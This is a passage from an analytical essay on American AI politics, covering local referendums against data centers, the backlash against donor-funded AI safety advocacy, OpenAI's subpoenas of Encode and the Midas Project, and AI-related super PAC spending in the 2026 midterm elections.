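Of the three kinds of action, the residents' campaigns have the most impressive recent record, but residents mostly want different things from the safety advocates who may see them as allies. Trapnell lists their worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the local grid, and Mahoney stresses utility bills and pollution. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, attributes the data center fight to populists of the left and right and treats AI safety groups as a separate faction.

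The remedies differ too. None of the 40 votes requires a developer to test a model, report an incident or hire an auditor. Grove City's voters can keep a data center off a 60-acre site, but they cannot control what a company trains elsewhere.

A company that loses in one town can also look for another, but that gets harder if whole states restrict data centers. In September the governor of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. The industry would not necessarily lose all of that capacity, because developers could build in the remaining states or abroad. It is too early to know how much construction the November votes will stop and how much they will move elsewhere.

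If enough projects failed, the shortage of computing power could slow the training of larger models, which PauseAI would welcome. But it would be a crude way to make AI safer, because careful developers would lose capacity along with reckless ones, and a company short of computing power might cut its safety research before it cut its next training run.

The better reason to care about these fights is that they produce organized citizens, whom safety advocates badly lack. People in dozens of towns now know how to draft a charter amendment, collect signatures and win an election, and they know one another. McAdam's study of Freedom Summer suggests that such ties and experience matter more than agreement with a cause. A politician who has watched Piqua's mayor lose office over a data center may listen more carefully the next time voters complain about AI.

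There is less evidence that this energy will transfer to rules on AI models. In the NBC poll, 56 percent of voters said that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about more than data centers. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI want to keep their distance from general anti-AI sentiment, partly because some in the industry portray local data center groups as saboteurs or foreign plants. That may protect PauseAI's reputation, but it also makes it harder to recruit people who have just learned how to win local campaigns.

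Labor power is also hard to transfer from one industry to another. Screenwriters can withhold scripts from a studio, but only the people who build AI models can withhold their work from an AI company. Those workers have sometimes used this power effectively. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of employees protested and some resigned. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had fired, and he returned within days. The OpenAI case should also worry safety advocates, because the staff defeated the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

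Members of a residents' group can also stop campaigning once the site is safe, much as the invented League's chapters moved on to school budgets. Conserve Ohio is a good test of whether they do, because its ten local campaigns have all won and its organizers can now choose what to ask for next.

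## The backlash against AI safety advocacy

Election officials counted the ballots against data centers, so that opposition clearly came from real residents. AI safety groups can't prove their support as easily. A few wealthy donors pay for much of their work, and opponents have used this to make a serious case against them.

The strongest version of the critics' argument is that donors who fear an AI catastrophe pay for advisers in congressional offices, think tanks whose experts testify, and campaigns that claim to speak for ordinary people. A senator can hear the same warning from her own aide, an expert witness and a protester outside without realizing that the same donor helped pay for all three. They add that the rules these advocates want, such as licenses for advanced models, are ones the largest AI companies can most easily afford. And if the same donors pay for much of what the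 public hears about AI, polls in favor of regulation partly reflect their spending. This argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, since sincere donors can still crowd out everyone else.

### The fellows in Senate offices

Politico made much of this case in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress.

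Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, in 2023, more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation. Experts from both testified to Congress about long-term risks from AI.

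Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks but did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot also argued that Congress needs technical staff to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering it, and even critics of the program agreed that Washington was short of such staff.

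The grants and placements are well documented and are strong evidence of access, but there is much less evidence of what the fellows changed. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, and other offices said that senior staff supervised theirs. Three years later, Congress has not passed a licensing law.

Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from biased systems, misinformation and threats to copyright and privacy. This is plausible, because a committee can hold only so many hearings, but hard to test.

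The complaint about disclosure is easier to accept. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy fellows through an arm's-length foundation. Most people would want to know about such funding, whatever they thought of the fellows' work.

### Who gains from the rules

Raji also thought that licensing would entrench the leading companies, because few others could afford to comply. Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of them. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Moskovitz said that any profit would go to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president, and one of its senior officers sat on Anthropic's board.

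Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that such rules would do the opposite of what Raji feared, because if they applied only to the most powerful models, they would burden companies with vast resources and leave startups alone. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners."

Who is right depends on the rule. California's SB 53 places its main duties only on the largest developers, so any competitive advantage it creates goes to startups. A license like the one in the proposed MONITOR Act is closer to what Raji feared, because a new company that had caught up with the leaders would need approval before releasing its best model.

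Trump administration officials used this worry to attack AI companies. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation.

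Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rebutted the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The record does not support "principally responsible," since other groups sponsored both of California's bills. A better version of Sacks's argument starts from Anthropic's own account that SB 53 formalized what many leading developers already did. Complying with such a rule costs Anthropic little, but it costs more for a rival that has done less safety work. The rule may still be good policy, but Anthropic has a commercial reason to support it.

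### Did donors manufacture public worry?

In November 2025 Sacks went further and blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex." *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups working on catastrophic risk. Weiss-Blatt estimated that a handful of donors, Moskovitz by far the largest, had put more than $1 billion into the field, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one" rather than grassroots. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, later put the funding at $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes money for left-of-center political causes.

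Sacks argued that the money had changed minds, citing polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many ways besides their AI safety charities.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism (the philanthropic movement behind much of this funding), gave Roytburg a better counterargument. Most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors mostly worry about extinction. If the donors had manufactured public opinion, the public would probably share their main fear. The voters who rejected data centers fit this description, since they mostly worried about things like water and electricity. Donors may have added to a general unease about AI, but nobody has measured by how much.

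Sacks's side also lost ground inside the government. According to Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a new frontier model made officials reconsider their view that fears about AI safety were overblown. Sacks has since moved to a lesser advisory role.

### Is Humans First a grassroots group?

The charge that safety groups fake their popular support fits Humans First better than it fits the others. The group campaigns for limits on AI and organizes protests against data centers. Its chair, Amy Kremer, helped start the Tea Party and organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol.

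According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, two staff members of the Center for AI Safety incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and the Center gave it a loan. The group went public in March as a nonpartisan organization with a left wing and a right wing. In April it became purely conservative, with Kremer in charge. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had helped start the group and wanted it to stay nonpartisan, left.

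Critics on the right called Humans First astroturf. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* described the group as a vehicle that effective altruists on the left built to win over conservatives. Kremer told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not donated to the Center in several years, and that the group had separated from the Center before she joined.

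Much of the critics' account is documented. Staff at a donor-funded charity founded the group, and Kremer acknowledges that it has not repaid the loan, though she won't say how large it is. Moskovitz may never have given Kremer money directly, but he paid for much of the Center, which lent her group its first money. Open Philanthropy had given the Center more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

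The claim that the protesters are fake is much weaker. One political consultant said photographs of them were AI-generated, but this appears to be false. At a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people who had come in heavy rain and wildfire smoke to oppose a local data center. They included Democrats and Republicans, and most seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, a local organizer, learned from journalists that day about Kremer's role in January 6.

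The protesters were residents who had been attending council meetings on their own and used a national day of protest to draw attention to their fight. They had not joined Humans First, paid for it or chosen its chair, so Kremer cannot claim to represent them when she meets legislators in Washington. If this is astroturf, it is an unusual kind, because the protesters were genuine and the sponsor is only partly hidden.

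Build American AI, a pro-industry campaign, cited its mailing list as evidence of "grassroots" activism, although it had built the list mostly through paid advertising, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. By the end of 2025, the campaign had received $500,000 from Leading the Future, the industry's main election fund.

Leicht had predicted that opponents would use safety funding to discredit popular support, and they did so with Humans First. According to Transformer, their criticism played a significant part in the group's decision to become purely conservative, though Kremer says the left and right simply organize differently. The change did not satisfy the critics. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), conservative outlets have disavowed the group, and people complained that liberals with anti-Trump signs had turned up at its protests.

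It is less clear that officials stopped listening. In May more than 60 allies of President Trump signed a Humans First letter asking him to vet the most powerful models before release. The White House was already considering stronger rules, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) judged that such pressure would become harder to ignore.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought Nathan Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI at his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees and was one of the bill's sponsors. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, along with Tyler Johnston and the group he founded, the Midas Project, a small organization that monitors AI companies (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

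The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk over its nonprofit mission and governance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a post fiercely critical of the company, reproduces all nine requests to Encode. Six name Musk and ask about matters such as donations from him or his part in founding Encode. Others go well beyond Musk, asking for a list of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates, and "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI."

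Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had invited questions by filing a brief in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Kwon said "all documents" is standard opening language, which lawyers on both sides negotiate down. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. But it had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements, and Calvin thought this request could have gutted the bill.

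Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53. Johnston said his group had taken no part in the lawsuit, and that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk paid him, he would have answered "man I wish." He said OpenAI had instead demanded, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

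Kwon's explanation accounts reasonably well for the requests about Musk, but not for a demand for all of a sponsor's messages about a bill that would regulate OpenAI, even if the lawyers expected to settle for less. Calvin believes the subpoena was meant to intimidate. Its text is consistent with that but cannot show what OpenAI's executives intended.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed in September. Encode refused to hand over documents and says it heard nothing more. Calvin kept quiet until the signing because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to overshadow the bill. The Midas Project suffered more lasting harm. According to Futurism, Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the group after news coverage of the case. OpenAI's reputation suffered too, and its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

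A membership group would also have had something to fear, since a list of members can be as sensitive as a list of donors. In the 1950s Alabama tried to make the NAACP reveal the names of its members in the state, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not do so. But a large federation can usually find a lawyer among its members and spread the cost, while a group with three employees can lose weeks of work responding to one letter.

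### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after the authorities and its own security staff warned of a threat, which they attributed to an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements condemning violence. Within days, Transformer described the threat as alleged and the details as still emerging.

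A group can do little more than issue a statement like this afterwards, and it may not help much. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a news site called Acutus criticized PauseAI and accused AI safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism." PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* cites an investigation that points to OpenAI as the site's likely backer. PauseAI is an interested party, and the link is far from proven.

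Critics who ask about grants, fellows and loans are exploiting advocates' dependence on patrons, as OpenAI was when it demanded Encode's list of funders. Critics who cite a threat or an attack are exploiting the fact that a movement cannot control everyone who supports it. A stranger's behavior at a rally can't easily harm RAND, and a volunteer group with no money has no billionaire donor for critics to question. Humans First is open to both criticisms because it received an undisclosed loan from a donor-funded charity and does not choose its protesters' signs.

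Remedies for criticism of an advocacy group's funding can conflict with remedies for criticism of its members' conduct. PauseAI tries to limit the damage individuals can do by forbidding illegal acts and keeping the power to expel whole chapters. Somebody has to enforce those rules, and PauseAI pays its executive team largely with donations. Replacing the donors with thousands of dues-paying members would address the criticism about money, but PauseAI would then be held responsible for the conduct of thousands more people.

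### The money behind the 2026 campaigns

Both sides then took the argument into the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders.

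On the other side, Public First Action is a social welfare nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards. It funds three super PACs, one for each party and one that backs both. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation speaks for it. Anthropic has given it a total of $40 million on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, and Amodei gave $1 million to one of its super PACs. Anthropic's money can still help the group's campaign work indirectly, because the group can use it to pay for lobbying and save other donors' money for campaigns.

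Those other donors are mostly anonymous. By June 2026 Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If the figure is right, the other $60 million came from people or organizations the group does not have to name.

Guardrails Alliance is smaller and has a broader base. Gage lists its donors as employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It wants to make AI industry money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that in October the group announced $1.2 million in spending against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Under pressure from tech workers, Brockman had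 recently withdrawn from Leading the Future a donation of $25 million, about twenty times what Guardrails spent on its advertisements.

Most voters would not have known that the two big networks were fighting over AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs also changed how they portrayed Trump to suit the audience.

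### The Bores primary

The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

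*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million. The larger figure may include spending by cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC, which had spent nearly $2 million on Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Because all the candidates were Democrats, this race is a better test of the effect of the spending than any in November, and neither network had a clear success. The safety side outspent the industry by almost two to one and lost. The industry helped defeat a prominent critic, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge suggests that the race persuaded the industry to keep a lower profile.

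### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election spending range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they include different spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the largest total, which combines AI with cryptocurrency. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) gives one of the smallest, which covers only the two big networks.

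| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $50 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, in nearly 50 races (Curi) |
| $50.7 million | The same two networks, in primaries only (Sledge) |
| $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs, from a tracker run by Transformer (Gage) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, from White's tracker (Stan) |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together (White) |

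White attributes $170 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million. The small remaining gap may exist because the two trackers include different committees or treat recent spending differently. In the South Carolina Senate race, for instance, Leading the Future's network had spent $3.2 million according to federal records and $4.8 million according to press reports at the same time.

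Leading the Future reported raising more than $140 million. By early November it had paid out roughly $52 million, most of it to its own two party-specific super PACs, so adding those payments to what the super PACs spent would count the same dollars twice.

By Gage's count, safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million and the industry side spent $27.9 million. This is striking because the safety movement complains of being outspent, but the count covers only money spent directly for or against candidates. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Even after Brockman's withdrawal, its fundraising total implies that it spent much more than $27.9 million, unless some of the money it announced never arrived. The count also leaves out state races, where Meta has funded super PACs of its own.

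### What happened in November

Gage lists how each group's candidates and targets fared.

| Group | Results on November 3 |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost three competitive races (South Carolina's Senate seat and House seats in Montana and North Carolina); won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Four named Democrats won; four of five named Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five of its targets lost |
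| Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group | All six of its targets lost |

Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and party explains nearly all the results in the table. Gage names 13 candidates whom the two big networks supported in notable races. All the Democrats among them won, and all the Republicans lost except Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska whom Public First backed. In one Florida district the networks supported opposing candidates, and the industry's candidate, a Democrat, beat Public First's Republican.

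The perfect record of the two populist groups needs the same caution, as Gage herself says. Both targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so their 11 defeated targets are ten people, nine of them Republicans. A Democratic wave cannot explain the tenth defeat, in which Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. AI money may have hurt him, but so may anything else that voters on the left disliked about him.

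The November election was a poor test of the industry's political spending because little of it went to close races. Five days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centers and AI systems that threaten their jobs. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

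Analysts disagree about whether AI itself influenced votes. Most voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers mattered to their choice, but people readily say this about an issue when a pollster names it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. That is the safer reading, since nobody has yet compared similar districts with and without campaigns about AI. The two networks' advertisements would be little help in such a comparison, because most were about other subjects.

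The election may still affect AI policy because the winners can write bills, whether or not AI was the reason they won. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is going to Congress. So is Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. Michigan elected Abdul El-Sayed to the Senate after he called for a ban on superintelligence and named AI as the most important issue in the campaign.

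### An AI company as a patron

Public First presents itself as a challenger to "Big Tech," but for months its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Molly White told Michigan Public that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." OpenAI had little evidence when it asked whether a commercial rival was behind Encode, but Public First's funding from such a rival is disclosed.

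This is a harder problem than the one Politico described in 2023. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic has shareholders and competitors, and it sells the product that Public First wants to regulate. Anthropic may sincerely want safety rules, as its employees' personal donations suggest, but it may also prefer rules that suit its own way of working. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart as long as Anthropic and Public First want the same laws.

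Guardrails Alliance has a better claim to independence, since teachers and professors do not sell AI models. Union members can also vote out leaders who spend their money badly. But they joined to bargain over pay and working conditions, and probably few of them were asked about a House race in Montana. A super PAC has no members of its own, so even this money is spent by people one step removed from those who paid it.

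Public First could answer its critics by naming its other donors and by backing a strong bill that Anthropic opposes. The SAFE AI Act may give it the chance to do the second, because the bill would place government evaluators inside Anthropic too.
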